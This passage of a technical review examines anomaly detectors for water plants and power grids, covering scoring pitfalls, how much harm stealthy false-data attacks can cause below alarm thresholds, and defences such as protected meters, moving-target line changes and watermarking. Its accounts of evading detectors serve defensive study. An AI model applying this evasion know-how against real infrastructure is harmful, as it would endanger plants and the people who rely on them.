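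Small choices, such as window length, can matter more than the type of model. Extending PCA's window from one reading to seven raised its F1 on SWaT from 0.817 to 0.879, but lowered it on BATADAL from 0.875 to 0.600. BATADAL's readings are hourly, so seven of them cover far more time than seven of SWaT's.

Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, similarly found that simple methods such as clustering and support vector machines performed very well on a simulated autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing. Changing environmental conditions caused more difficulty, and benchmarks recorded over a few days contain little such change.

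A comparison therefore doesn't represent learned detectors fairly if it includes only a basic autoencoder or only the latest network. PCA takes so little compute that every comparison can include it.

### How one alarm can count as a whole attack

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Point adjustment, a common scoring method, gives a detector credit for every time step of an attack if it raises an alarm at any moment during that attack. False alarms still count individually.

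In BATADAL, attack 8 lasted 70 hours, and the autoencoder was in alarm for 21% of it, about 15 hours. Point adjustment would count all 70 hours as detected. Over the seven attacks, the autoencoder's detected time would rise from about 134 hours to the full 407. The table applies the same adjustment to the other detectors, using their average precision and recall and assuming at least one alarm in every attack. The last row is a hypothetical detector that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random in 5% of hours. Its score allows for it missing some of the shorter attacks.

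| Detector | Attacked hours flagged, of 407 | False alarms | F1 | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by Claude Opus 5.5 | 356 | 46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PCA | 142 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 134 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Random alarms | 20 | 84 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

After adjustment, the autoencoder overtakes the physical checks because it raises fewer false alarms. The random device scores 0.87, almost as high as the physical checks scored without adjustment.

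*PhaseNet++* (2026), which proposes a learned detector for SWaT, rejects point adjustment for this reason and reports unadjusted scores, which it calls conservative but more informative. Reporting the share of attacks detected alongside the false-alarm rate gives credit for a single useful alarm without inflating F1.

Other scores can also mislead. The BATADAL ranking score gives 0.75 to an alarm that never switches off, more than the last-placed entry earned. Ranking the entries by F1 instead would move the runner-up to fourth place. Scores based on hours depend heavily on the longest attacks, and two of the seven test attacks account for 44% of the attacked hours. The Aachen researchers also found that the best method depended on the measure when they compared ways of converting continuous readings into categories for a detector. Help Net Security reports that one method had the best accuracy,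 another had the best recall, and a third did best on measures that combined detection with timing.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmark scores also don't measure how well a detector withstands adaptive attackers, because the attacks are fixed recordings or simulations made before anyone built the detector. Erba writes in his doctoral thesis that his frameworks for testing detectors against concealment enable the first systematic security analysis of this kind. Hu and colleagues criticise the usual practice of training once on a fixed dataset, which may leave a detector unprepared for subtler attacks. A detector can therefore score highest on SWaT or BATADAL and still fail against attackers like those who evaded the autoencoder by falsifying readings from a few sensors.

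A benchmark to settle which kind detects more attacks would need a plant about which nothing has been published, so that neither researchers nor language models could know the attacks in advance. Supporters of each approach would build their own detectors from the same data on normal operation, with equal time for tuning. The organisers would hold every detector to the same false-alarm limit, perhaps one a week.

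The physical-model teams should receive a network model with realistic errors. Taormina and colleagues recommend simulating varied demand, starting tank levels and sequences of attacks. Organisers could also vary the errors in pipe roughness and pump performance, from none to somewhat more than a utility would expect. If small errors eliminated the hydraulic model's lead, its 2017 win would be due more to the error-free network model than to the detection method.

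Each finished detector should be tested against a set of fixed attacks and then against an adaptive attacker. Scores should include the physical damage done before the first alarm because, as Urbina and colleagues point out, attackers can adjust the damage along a continuous range. The benchmark should also include checks mined from anonymous signals. If these mined checks did as well as checks written with full knowledge of the plant, the checks' advantage would come from testing narrow relations one at a time, which a learned detector could also do.

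## How much harm fits below the alarm threshold

Recall and the evasion rate measure how often attacks are detected, not how much damage they do. An attacker who adds one millimetre to a reported tank level will evade almost any detector, but the tank won't overflow. A high evasion rate matters only if the undetected attacks can do serious harm.

Urbina and colleagues proposed directly measuring how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm. They assume the attacker knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and always stays below the threshold. Researchers usually evaluate a detector by plotting the share of attacks it detects against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. That plot is useless against this attacker, who responds to a lower threshold by making the attack smaller, so the share detected stays at zero. The threshold does affect how much damage the attacker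 can do.

The vertical axis of their plot therefore shows the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, in whatever variable matters for safety, such as a tank's level. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which is the length of a test without attacks divided by the number of false alarms. This time is more useful to an operator than a false-alarm rate, whose meaning depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector decides every second, but one about every six weeks if it decides every hour.

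### Testing each step or adding up the residuals

If rₖ is the residual at step *k*, a per-step test raises an alarm when

|rₖ| > τ

where τ is the threshold. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. The designer sets the allowance δ slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S falls back towards zero unless the residuals stay large.

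Suppose the detector predicts each reading from the previous reported one, as a simple water balance does. Each residual then adds to the gap between the reported level and the true one. Without noise, a per-step test with a threshold of 3 lets an attacker add 3 at every step, or 90 in 30 steps. Under a CUSUM with an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 3, the attacker can add 4 at the first step, which brings S to 3. After that, the attacker can add only 1 per step without raising an alarm, so the total over 30 steps is at most 4 + 29, or 33.

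| Steps | Largest total, per-step test | Largest total, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 30 | 90 | 33 |
| 100 | 300 | 103 |

The per-step test is stricter for an attack that lasts a single step, and the CUSUM is stricter for anything longer.

With noise, a fair comparison sets both tests to the same time between false alarms. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so a CUSUM allowance of 1 is enough to keep S from drifting upwards. A per-step test needs a threshold of 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 3.29 for a rate of 0.1%, so making false alarms rarer allows the attacker a larger residual at every step. With a CUSUM, the designer can raise τ instead, which increases the total residual allowed to the attacker by a fixed amount, however long the attack lasts.

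### Measured deviations in water and on a simulated grid

In SWaT, the PLC closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, an attacker has to make the reported level 0.3 metres lower than the true level by the time the inlet closes. Urbina and colleagues measured the effect of 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a per-step test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. With a CUSUM, a threshold that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes kept the tank from overflowing.

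That interval is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also means more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The researchers consider this rate tolerable, but it might not be in a plant with dozens of tanks.

At the plant's acid-dosing stage, a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low when the detector used the most complex nonlinear model, and less than three when it used a simpler nonlinear model or a linear one. In another of the paper's tests, the simpler nonlinear model kept the pH above 5 for four minutes, so these times probably depend on the threshold. No model prevented the damage indefinitely, and the extra minutes help only if something other than the detector, such as a separate pH meter, prompts an operator to act.

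The CUSUM also did better on the signals from the large American water facility, where the simulated attacks lasted ten minutes. Predicting a signal partly from a closely correlated one limited the attacker further, as long as the attacker could falsify only one of the two.

Urbina and colleagues then simulated an attacker who controls equipment that regulates a grid's frequency. A model that used both commands and readings limited the possible frequency deviation to about a tenth of what a model using only past readings allowed. With proportional control, which responds to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60, but the attacker could still cause a brief deviation, and a sudden one of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. The integral term gave no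 lasting protection against false sensor readings.

Two plants with the same detector can therefore suffer very different damage from attacks that evade it equally often. This is the best reason to measure deviation, but it also means that a deviation measured on one plant is of little use for predicting the deviation on another.

### Errors that fade, stay or grow

These experiments give the largest deviations that the researchers found, and a better attacker might cause larger ones. Control theorists have tried to prove upper limits instead. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review this work and define the impact of an undetected attacker as

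I = max J(a), subject to f(r) ≤ τ

Here *a* is the attack, J is the harm it does, and f(r) is the number the detector compares with its threshold. J might be the error in the estimated state or the distance between a tank's level and its target.

The harm an attacker can do depends largely on whether the errors persist. In the 30-step example, they stayed and added up. If each error instead shrank by a tenth at every step, an attacker who added 3 per step could never push the total error above 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, however long the attack lasted. Under the CUSUM, the limit would be 10.

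Murguia and Ruths proved limits on the harm an attacker can do undetected when able to alter every sensor in a stable linear plant. In their simulated chemical reactor, with both tests set to a false-alarm rate of 2%, the limit for the per-step chi-squared test was 1.28 times the limit for the CUSUM. They say this ratio is at least two for two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their formula, which contains a square root, gives 1.5 to 2.1. If the plant is unstable, errors grow by themselves and neither test limits the harm.

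Huisman and colleagues calculated which states an undetected attacker could reach in a plant with four linked tanks. They measured the size of that region by summing its squared widths. The sum was 85,360 when the attacker controlled the level sensor of one lower tank, but only 1.28 for an upper tank's sensor, whose reading the controller doesn't use. An evasion rate would not distinguish these two attacks. Redesigning the controller without changing its normal behaviour cut the sum by 11% for the lower tank's sensor and by 16% for an attacker who controls all four sensors. The widths shrank by only about 6% and 8%.

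These calculations give outer limits, which can be much larger than the harm an attacker could really do. They also depend on the assumed noise. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below its target even if the noise isn't normally distributed, and found that this lets an attacker do more harm. For one sensor and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, requires a threshold of 20 on the squared, scaled residual, compared with 3.84 for normally distributed noise. The higher threshold lets the attacker add about 2.3 times as much at each step.

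An attack that could do a lot of harm may still be unlikely if it requires control of many components. Anand and colleagues report that, on the 14-bus grid, an attacker tampering with one generator must control two to six additional actuators to avoid detection, depending on the generator.

### Attacks that keep the residual near zero

A CUSUM's running total doesn't grow when residuals stay within its allowance. In *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019) tested an attacker who exploits this without knowing the alarm threshold. The running total stayed at zero while a SWaT tank overflowed. In the 30-step example, staying within the allowance would reduce the attacker's total only from 33 units to 30. The SWaT result seems to conflict with the finding that a CUSUM can prevent an overflow on the same plant. Different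 allowances may explain this, since a looser one lets the attacker add more at every step.

As a countermeasure, Ghaeini and colleagues trained classifiers on current readings, commands and residuals, and on totals over the previous two minutes. The best classifier, a random forest, flagged 99.6% of attacked records with a precision of 99.4%. A support vector machine flagged only 15%. When the researchers added noise, the share the random forest missed rose from 0.4% to as much as 4.5%. But the researchers split the records into training and test sets at random, so the two sets probably contained nearly identical records. The classifiers had also trained on labelled examples of the same attack, so the results are little evidence of how well they would detect an attacker who changes methods.

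Other countermeasures look for different traces or limit the time available:

- *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) tests whether the size and sign of the residuals still vary randomly. Tighter limits leave the attacker less freedom but cause more false alarms.
- *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random, so that some periods have few false alarms and others leave the attacker less room.
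- *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) proposes switching briefly to other residuals designed to reveal hidden attacks. The switch doesn't affect normal operation, and it makes the detector harder for an eavesdropper to learn.
- *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) restarts the controller at regular intervals even if there is no alarm. If a restart removed the attacker after ten steps, the totals in the example would be 30 and 13 instead of 90 and 33. It wouldn't help if the false readings came from a sensor.

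Some attacks leave no trace in the residual, for example when the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) excludes these and designs its detector to minimise the harm from other attacks that go undetected, rather than to detect as many attacks as possible.

Assuming that the attacker raises no alarms can also understate the harm. Detectors normally raise some false alarms, so an attacker could raise alarms at the same rate without changing the number that operators see. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the plant has additional tests. One simple test would be a second, much higher threshold, because ordinary false alarms rarely exceed the first one by much.

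### Bounding the harm from a reconstruction error

The same measure works for an autoencoder. Researchers can substitute its reconstruction error for |rₖ| in either test, measure the time between false alarms on normal data, and then search for the undetected attack that does the most damage. The study of pedestrian counters in Melbourne similarly measured how many pedestrian-hours an attacker could misplace without being detected.

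Proving that no attacker could cause more harm is much harder. With a water balance, a residual of two centimetres means the reported level is two centimetres from the predicted one, and the same equation shows how such gaps add up. But an autoencoder's reconstruction error of 0.02 means only that the network reproduced the readings fairly well, and Bouman and Heskes showed that this error can be small even for readings far from anything in the training data.

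Researchers who study certified robustness do prove limits for learned anomaly detectors, but of a different kind. Many of their proofs use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the anomaly score A can change:

|A(x) − A(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose L is 2, the alarm threshold is 3, and an undisguised attack would produce a score of 5. To lower the score by 2, the attacker has to change the readings by at least 1, so smaller changes can't hide the attack. But someone who controls a sensor can report any value in its range, so they may be able to make a large enough change.

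*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses Lipschitz constants to limit how far a reconstruction can move when the input changes. *ARTA* (2026) gives a similar limit for anomaly scores on time series, which are closer to plant data. However, it assumes the score has a Lipschitz constant and doesn't claim a global guarantee.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) certifies a detector that inspects photographs of products. For one type of product, the certificate guarantees an AUC of at least 98.2% when changes to the photographs have a total size of up to 0.2. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal item. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) reports a perfect AUC under attacks meant to hide anomalies, but this test used synthetic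 data.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) comes closest to what a plant would need. Its score approximates the distance from an input to the edge of the normal data, so an attacker who can change an input by a limited amount can disguise only anomalies that are already nearly normal. If the approximation held everywhere, readings that raised no alarm would be close to normal ones.

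Even that wouldn't limit the damage. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings to the monitor, the readings are at zero distance from normal data, and the tank can still overflow. A limit on harm also requires an equation or simulator that connects the readings to the plant, and at least some readings that the attacker can't falsify or that the controller acts on. None of these certificates includes that connection. Without it, undetected attacks can do real damage. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an attack evaded five detectors while a simulated car drifted 2.51 metres out of its lane.

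### Measuring both kinds of detector

Researchers could test whether evasion rates exaggerate the weakness of learned detectors by using one simulated water network to measure how much deviation an attack can cause without alerting a learned or a physics-based detector. They would need four detectors: a physical model and an autoencoder, each with a per-step test and with a CUSUM. Comparing a physical model that uses a CUSUM with an autoencoder that tests each step would credit the physical model with an advantage that comes from the CUSUM.

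If all four detectors are limited to one false alarm a week, the researchers will need several months of simulated normal operation to estimate the average time between false alarms well. For each detector, they would search for the false readings that raise a tank's true level the most without triggering an alarm, first with one compromised sensor and then with more. They could compare the physical model's results with a proven upper limit. A large gap would mean that the search was weak or the limit was loose, and the autoencoder's results would then deserve less trust too.

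Evaluations should also record damage from attacks that raise an alarm. An attacker who needs only 30 seconds to break a pump may not care about an alarm after 10 seconds, and a measure restricted to undetected attacks would exclude that damage.

The evasion rate would be a poor guide to risk if attackers evaded the autoencoder much more often than the physical model but could raise the water only slightly higher. The difference in evasion would reflect a real difference in protection if an attacker needed only one sensor to overflow the tank against the autoencoder but five against the physical model.

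## Defences that give the operator information the attacker lacks

To make false readings harder to hide, the operator needs something the attacker can't get from past readings, such as a meter the attacker can't alter, a setting that changes faster than the attacker can learn it, a secret signal or an accurate map of the plant. More data or a larger network probably won't help much. An attacker who learns from the same readings benefits from another year of data as much as the detector does.

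### A meter the attacker cannot change

In the three-meter example, an attacker who added 4 to every reading moved the estimate from 10 to 14 and left J at 0.32. If the operator protects the third meter with tamper-proof hardware and an encrypted link, the attacker can shift only the first two.

| Shift | Readings | Estimate | J | Alarm (threshold 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0, 10.4, 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.32 | No |
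| 1 | 11.0, 11.4, 9.6 | 10.67 | 1.79 | No |
| 2 | 12.0, 12.4, 9.6 | 11.33 | 4.59 | No |
| 3 | 13.0, 13.4, 9.6 | 12.0 | 8.72 | Yes |

Any shift above about 2.4 raises an alarm, so the attacker can move the estimate by at most 1.6. Without the protected meter, there was no limit. The operator also has to tell the software which meter to trust. Otherwise, in the last row, the standard procedure would delete the protected reading, because it has the largest normalised residual, and keep the two false ones.

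One protected meter is enough here because there is only one unknown. In a grid with *n* unknowns, an attacker needs a shift Hc that changes none of the protected readings to avoid detection. Such a shift exists unless the protected meters can determine the whole state by themselves, so full protection takes at least *n* protected meters.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) cites a result that implies the same minimum. An attacker who knows the grid's equations and controls *m* − *n* + 1 of the *m* meters, where *n* is the number of unknowns, can always avoid detection. The linear model of the 118-bus grid has 490 meters and 117 unknown angles, so the operator would have to protect at least 117 meters, nearly a quarter of the total. Their locations also matter, since protecting 117 meters crowded into one region would leave the rest of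 the grid exposed.

A utility that can't afford to protect the whole grid can protect only the parts that matter most. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, showed that finding the fewest meters needed to protect a chosen set of state variables is a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the lowest-weight set of links that joins given points. In the linear model, a protected flow reading fixes the difference in phase angle between the two ends of a line. A chain of protected lines from the reference bus therefore fixes the angle at the last bus in the chain. To protect several buses with few meters, the operator looks for chains that share lines. Bi and Zhang's approximate method needed far less computation than an exact search and gave nearly as good a result.

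The main drawback of protecting meters is cost. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) cites the expense of upgrades such as encryption as a reason to look for other defences. Protection also has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the control centre, because an encrypted link will still deliver a false value from a tampered sensor. If a line goes out of service, the remaining protected meters may no longer be enough to determine the grid's full state.

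### Changing the lines so that old knowledge fails

In moving-target defence, the operator changes the equations that the readings must satisfy. The operator can do this with D-FACTS, devices on some transmission lines that raise or lower the line's reactance. After a change, false readings that used to satisfy the equations may no longer do so.

Suppose two parallel lines join the same two buses. The angle difference is the same for both, so flow times reactance must also be the same. Each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, but the readings in the table omit it. An attacker who has learned that the two flows are always equal adds 10 megawatts to both.

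| Reactance of the two lines | Flow readings (MW) | Flow × reactance | Gap, in standard deviations | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 45, 45 (true) | 45, 45 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 1 | 55, 55 (false) | 55, 55 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 1.25 | 50, 40 (true) | 50, 50 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 1.25 | 60, 50 (false) | 60, 62.5 | 3.1 | Yes |

If the attacker had added only 3 megawatts, the gap after the change would have been 0.9 standard deviations, which would usually pass. A bigger change in reactance would expose smaller falsifications but would also push more power away from the cheapest routes.

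Chen and colleagues simulated a demanding attacker, who satisfies the grid's equations and then adjusts the false readings until a neural network classifies them as normal too. Besides changing the lines, they replaced the single network with a pool of ten. Each started as a copy of one original network with its weights randomly altered by up to 10%, and then trained on attacks of a different size. The ten networks vote, and the operator replaces the whole pool at intervals. False readings that fool one network may not fool most of the others. These are the results on the 14-bus grid:

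| Defence | Attacks detected | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network, with any of four hardening methods | 0% | None |
| Small line changes only | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large line changes only | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Pool of networks only | 94.2% | None |
| Small line changes and a pool of networks | Over 99% | 0.1% |

For a grid that spends $1 million a day on generation, the combined defence would cost about $1,000 a day, compared with $16,000 for large line changes alone. It detected over 99% of the attacks on the 30-bus and 118-bus grids, where small line changes alone detected 2% and 5%. Preparing the new networks took about 26 minutes, which is fast enough if the lines change every few hours. Chen and colleagues consider that often enough to stay ahead of an attacker who has to learn each new setting.

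However, the attackers who faced a fixed network in these tests knew its current version, while those who faced the moving defence knew only the old line settings and the original network. Much of the gap between 0% and 99% therefore comes from keeping the current settings secret, and an attacker inside the control centre might be able to read them. The cost figures also exclude buying the devices, on the assumption that the grid already has them.

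### Changing the lines only after an alarm

Attacks are rare, so constant changes spend money on many days when nothing is wrong. Xu, Higgins and colleagues (2022), in *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack*, used a learned detector to decide when to make a change. Their method has four steps:

1. An LSTM autoencoder tests the latest six sets of readings, taken five minutes apart.
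2. If it raises an alarm, the software searches for a nearby grid state whose readings the autoencoder would accept. The difference between this state and the reported one is an estimate of the attack.
3. The software chooses line settings that would make such an attack visible to the ordinary grid test, while changing the real power flows as little as possible.
4. The grid test checks the next set of readings. A real attack should now produce a large residual, and a false alarm shouldn't.

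On the simulated 14-bus grid, the autoencoder alone raised false alarms on 12.84% of normal readings, about 37 a day. Adding the second check cut this to 1.84%, or about five a day. The table compares the triggered method with a defence that changes the lines for every set of readings.

| | Constant changes | Changes after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, one bus falsified by 10–20% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
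| Detection, two buses falsified by 10–20% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Detection, three buses falsified by 10–20% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Extra generation cost in normal operation | 0.628% | 0.005% |

The third step keeps the real flows steady because an attacker can also watch for changes. In the two-line example, an attacker who saw true readings of 50 and 40 would know that the lines no longer matched, and a careful one would stop and collect new data. Such an attacker always noticed constant changes but missed triggered ones in 35% to 81% of cases, depending on the attack.

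The triggered method saves money but misses the attacks that the autoencoder misses, which is why it caught fewer of the weakest ones. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know exactly which patterns the autoencoder has learned. An attacker who can evade the autoencoder will never trigger a line change. The simulation also put an adjustable device on every line, far more devices than a utility is likely to have.

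### Changing network addresses in a water plant

Operators of water plants, which have no line reactances to adjust, can instead change the network addresses of their controllers. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives seven devices temporary addresses from a pool of 32 and changes them about every 160 seconds. Attackers who scan the network then have trouble finding the controllers they are targeting.

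Changing addresses can delay a command to a pump or valve at a bad moment. In simulations based on the SWaT plant, changes at random times pushed a tank level or the pH outside its safe range 18 times in 50 half-hour runs. BALLAST uses an LSTM to forecast the levels and pH over the next ten seconds and blocks a change if the forecast comes too close to a limit. It had no violations in 50 runs, compared with five for the next-best method. Its true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8% of runs, and its advantage over the next-best method narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

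With BALLAST, the share of an attacker's probes that reached a live device fell from 99.5% to 14.8%. The 99.5% is partly due to the attacker finding every device within 12 seconds and spending the rest of the half hour probing addresses already known to work. BALLAST increased the time needed to find the devices to about five minutes. This delay is useful but short compared with the average of 42 days that ransomware groups stay inside industrial networks, a figure cited by Nijsse and colleagues.

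BALLAST gives no protection once an attacker learns a controller's real address, for example from an engineer's compromised computer. It also doesn't make false readings easier to recognise, so it complements a detector rather than improving one. The tests used an emulated network and a simulated plant. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that some commercial network switches may be too slow for the method in its present form.

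### A secret signal in the control commands

Watermarking tests whether sensor readings are live. The operator adds a small random signal to the commands and checks that its effect appears in the readings. Replayed readings can't show this effect because they were recorded before the signal was added.

Suppose a controller raises or lowers a pump's target flow by 1 litre a minute, with a new random choice every second but equal numbers of increases and decreases. The flow meter's noise has a standard deviation of 5 litres a minute, so the signal is invisible in any single reading. The monitor knows the sequence, however. It subtracts the flow it would expect without the signal, reverses the sign of the result whenever the signal was negative, and averages over time. The average should be close to 1 for live readings and close to 0 for a replay. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the error rates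 are as follows:

| Length of the test | Standard deviation of the average | Live readings that raise an alarm | Replays that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| 400 seconds | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 900 seconds | 0.17 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the pump responds immediately and by a known amount. The level in a large tank would barely move, so the test would take much longer. Doubling the signal would cut the test time to a quarter but disturb the flow twice as much. Constant small adjustments may also wear out pumps and valves.

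Watermarking works best against an attacker who replaces the readings. An attacker who instead adds 20 litres a minute to the live readings leaves the watermark signal in place, because the constant cancels out of the average. The two-sided noise test has the same weakness, since shifted readings keep their noise. An attacker who sees the commands can also learn the watermark signal and add the expected response to the false readings.

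A watermark is hardest to keep secret from an attacker who has hijacked a PLC, because the PLC must receive the signal to act on it. A watermark would have exposed the recording that the earlier version of Stuxnet replayed. But the malware also intercepted the commands to the valves, so a more elaborate version might have imitated the response. This is consistent with the proof by Pasqualetti and colleagues that secret test signals don't help against an attacker who knows everything about a linear plant.

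### Learned detectors with physics built in

A physics-informed network learns from data but also takes account of known equations. The simplest way to do this is to add a penalty during training. The forecasting network in BALLAST learns by minimising

prediction error + 0.5 × Σ |inflow − outflow − change in stored volume per second|

where the sum runs over the tanks. The penalty discourages forecasts in which water appears or vanishes. Without it, the error in keeping the pH at its target rose from 0.048 to 0.180, and the plant left its safe range twice in 50 runs. This is good evidence that the penalty improves forecasts, but nobody was trying to deceive the network in that test.

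Much of the evidence for physics-informed detectors has the same limitation. The physics-informed graph network tested on BATADAL and the detector that Aftabi and colleagues combined with state estimation both did very well, but the tests used attacks that were not adapted to these detectors.

Built-in physics may not be enough, because the general form of the power equations is in any textbook and an attacker can use it too. Xiao and Weng built it into the attacker's autoencoder. They note that an ordinary autoencoder may produce physically impossible readings when someone alters its latent code, even if it reconstructs normal readings perfectly. Their version first turns the state into the products and trigonometric terms that appear in the power equations, so it only has to learn a linear relation. This helps the false readings stay close to the measurement manifold.

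The best evidence of resistance to evasion is still the Melbourne pedestrian study, where a conservation law limited the damage even though the attacker knew the whole detector, including the law. The benefit must therefore have come from the pedestrian counters the attacker couldn't alter.

Physical checks have also limited the damage from attacks on training data. Nijsse and colleagues tested their filter, which checks a shared autoencoder's training data against nine physical relations. Three of the ten plants were malicious and had adjusted their false data to satisfy these relations, but the filter prevented 78% of the loss in recall that the data would otherwise have caused (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). A plant could still defeat the filter by submitting genuine data and training on different data.

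In BALLAST, checks for mass balance and for sudden disagreements between forecasts and readings cut the success rate of poisoning attacks on the forecasting network from 78.5% to 12.1%. The attacker could corrupt a tenth of the records but didn't try to satisfy the mass balance. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who falsified both the levels and the command logs could satisfy it.

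Both poisoning studies used the equations as a separate check on the data, not as part of the network. Researchers could test built-in physics directly by training the same autoencoder with and without the physics penalty, setting both versions to the same false-alarm rate, and letting an attacker adapt to each.

### Checks on the loops of a grid

Loop checks use a map of the grid to identify which lines form each closed loop. They multiply the power flow on each line by that line's reactance and test whether the results add up to zero around every loop. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* describes a way to do this without knowing the reactances. In their place, the software uses the multipliers that kept the sums closest to zero in past readings.

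The method breaks the grid into the shortest loops it can, because short loops need less data. According to the study's formula, with 100 past sets of readings, errors in the multipliers raise the average squared error by about 3% for a loop of four lines and 10% for a loop of ten.

The study also derives an attack, but wrongly states that it leaves the grid test's residual unchanged. The attacker takes the part of the readings that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which is roughly perpendicular to the measurement manifold, and adds a multiple of it to the readings. The residual consists of exactly that part, so the attack enlarges it.

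In the three-meter example, the readings are 10.0, 10.4 and 9.6, and the parts that a linear autoencoder fails to reconstruct are 0, 0.4 and −0.4. If the attacker adds four times these amounts to the readings, they become 10.0, 12.0 and 8.0. The estimate is still 10, but J rises from 0.32 to 8, above the threshold of 5.99, so the attack raises an alarm without misleading the operator. The version for the full AC model has a related problem. It looks for changes of state that barely affect the readings, so the false readings barely differ from the true ones and can't do much harm.

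The detection results for this attack are therefore weak evidence about more dangerous ones. But the study also tested three earlier attacks that learn from past readings, and the table gives the range of F1 scores across them. The second column of scores is for a method that also looks for relations in past data but doesn't use the map.

| Grid | Loop check | Similar method without the map | LSTM detector | Grid test |
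|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 0.49–0.50 | 0.32 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.35–0.38 |
| 30-bus | 0.94–0.96 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.43–0.50 |
| 57-bus | 0.99 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.18–0.19 |
| 118-bus | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.74–0.75 |

The map seems to have helped a lot on the 30-bus and 57-bus grids but hardly at all on the largest grid. On the smallest grid, the LSTM beat the loop check on two of the three attacks. The study suggests that the loop check works better on larger grids because they have more loops. The 14-bus grid has only seven independent loops, compared with 69 in the 118-bus grid.

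The software may not score as well in a control room, however. It sets its threshold by dividing the errors in the data under test into two groups, normal and attacked. On a day without an attack, it would still look for two groups and could label ordinary readings as attacked. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

The loop check's large lead over the grid test is also suspicious. In the linear model, if every line has one flow meter, the loops together test the same part of the readings as the grid test's residual. The loop check therefore can't use more information than a grid test with accurate line data. The gap between 0.99 and 0.18 on the 57-bus grid probably comes from the alarm rules or other settings.

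A shift of the form Hc also passes the loop check, because it leaves every loop's sum unchanged. The check can catch only attackers whose learned version of the grid is inaccurate. It can't use a loop with a missing meter, and it doesn't work on networks without loops. But it could be a good substitute for the grid test where the operator has a reliable map but poor data on the lines.

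## Choosing, combining and maintaining detectors in a grid or water plant

Every detector, including the loop check, suits some plants better than others. The choice of main detector depends on how good the plant model is, how much the meters overlap, how often the plant changes and who is available to handle the alarms.

### Which detector should lead

An engineer can test the plant model by running the physical check on several weeks of ordinary readings. If the model is good, the residuals average close to zero and false alarms are about as frequent as the designer intended. A high false-alarm rate can also come from thresholds that don't suit the meter noise, even when the equations are right. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the standard grid test raised false alarms on 22% of normal readings when the meter noise was correlated. Their two-sided test, with limits taken from normal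 readings under the same kind of noise, kept the rate between 4.3% and 6.4% for every kind of noise they tried. It is therefore worth resetting the thresholds from the plant's own data before abandoning the equations.

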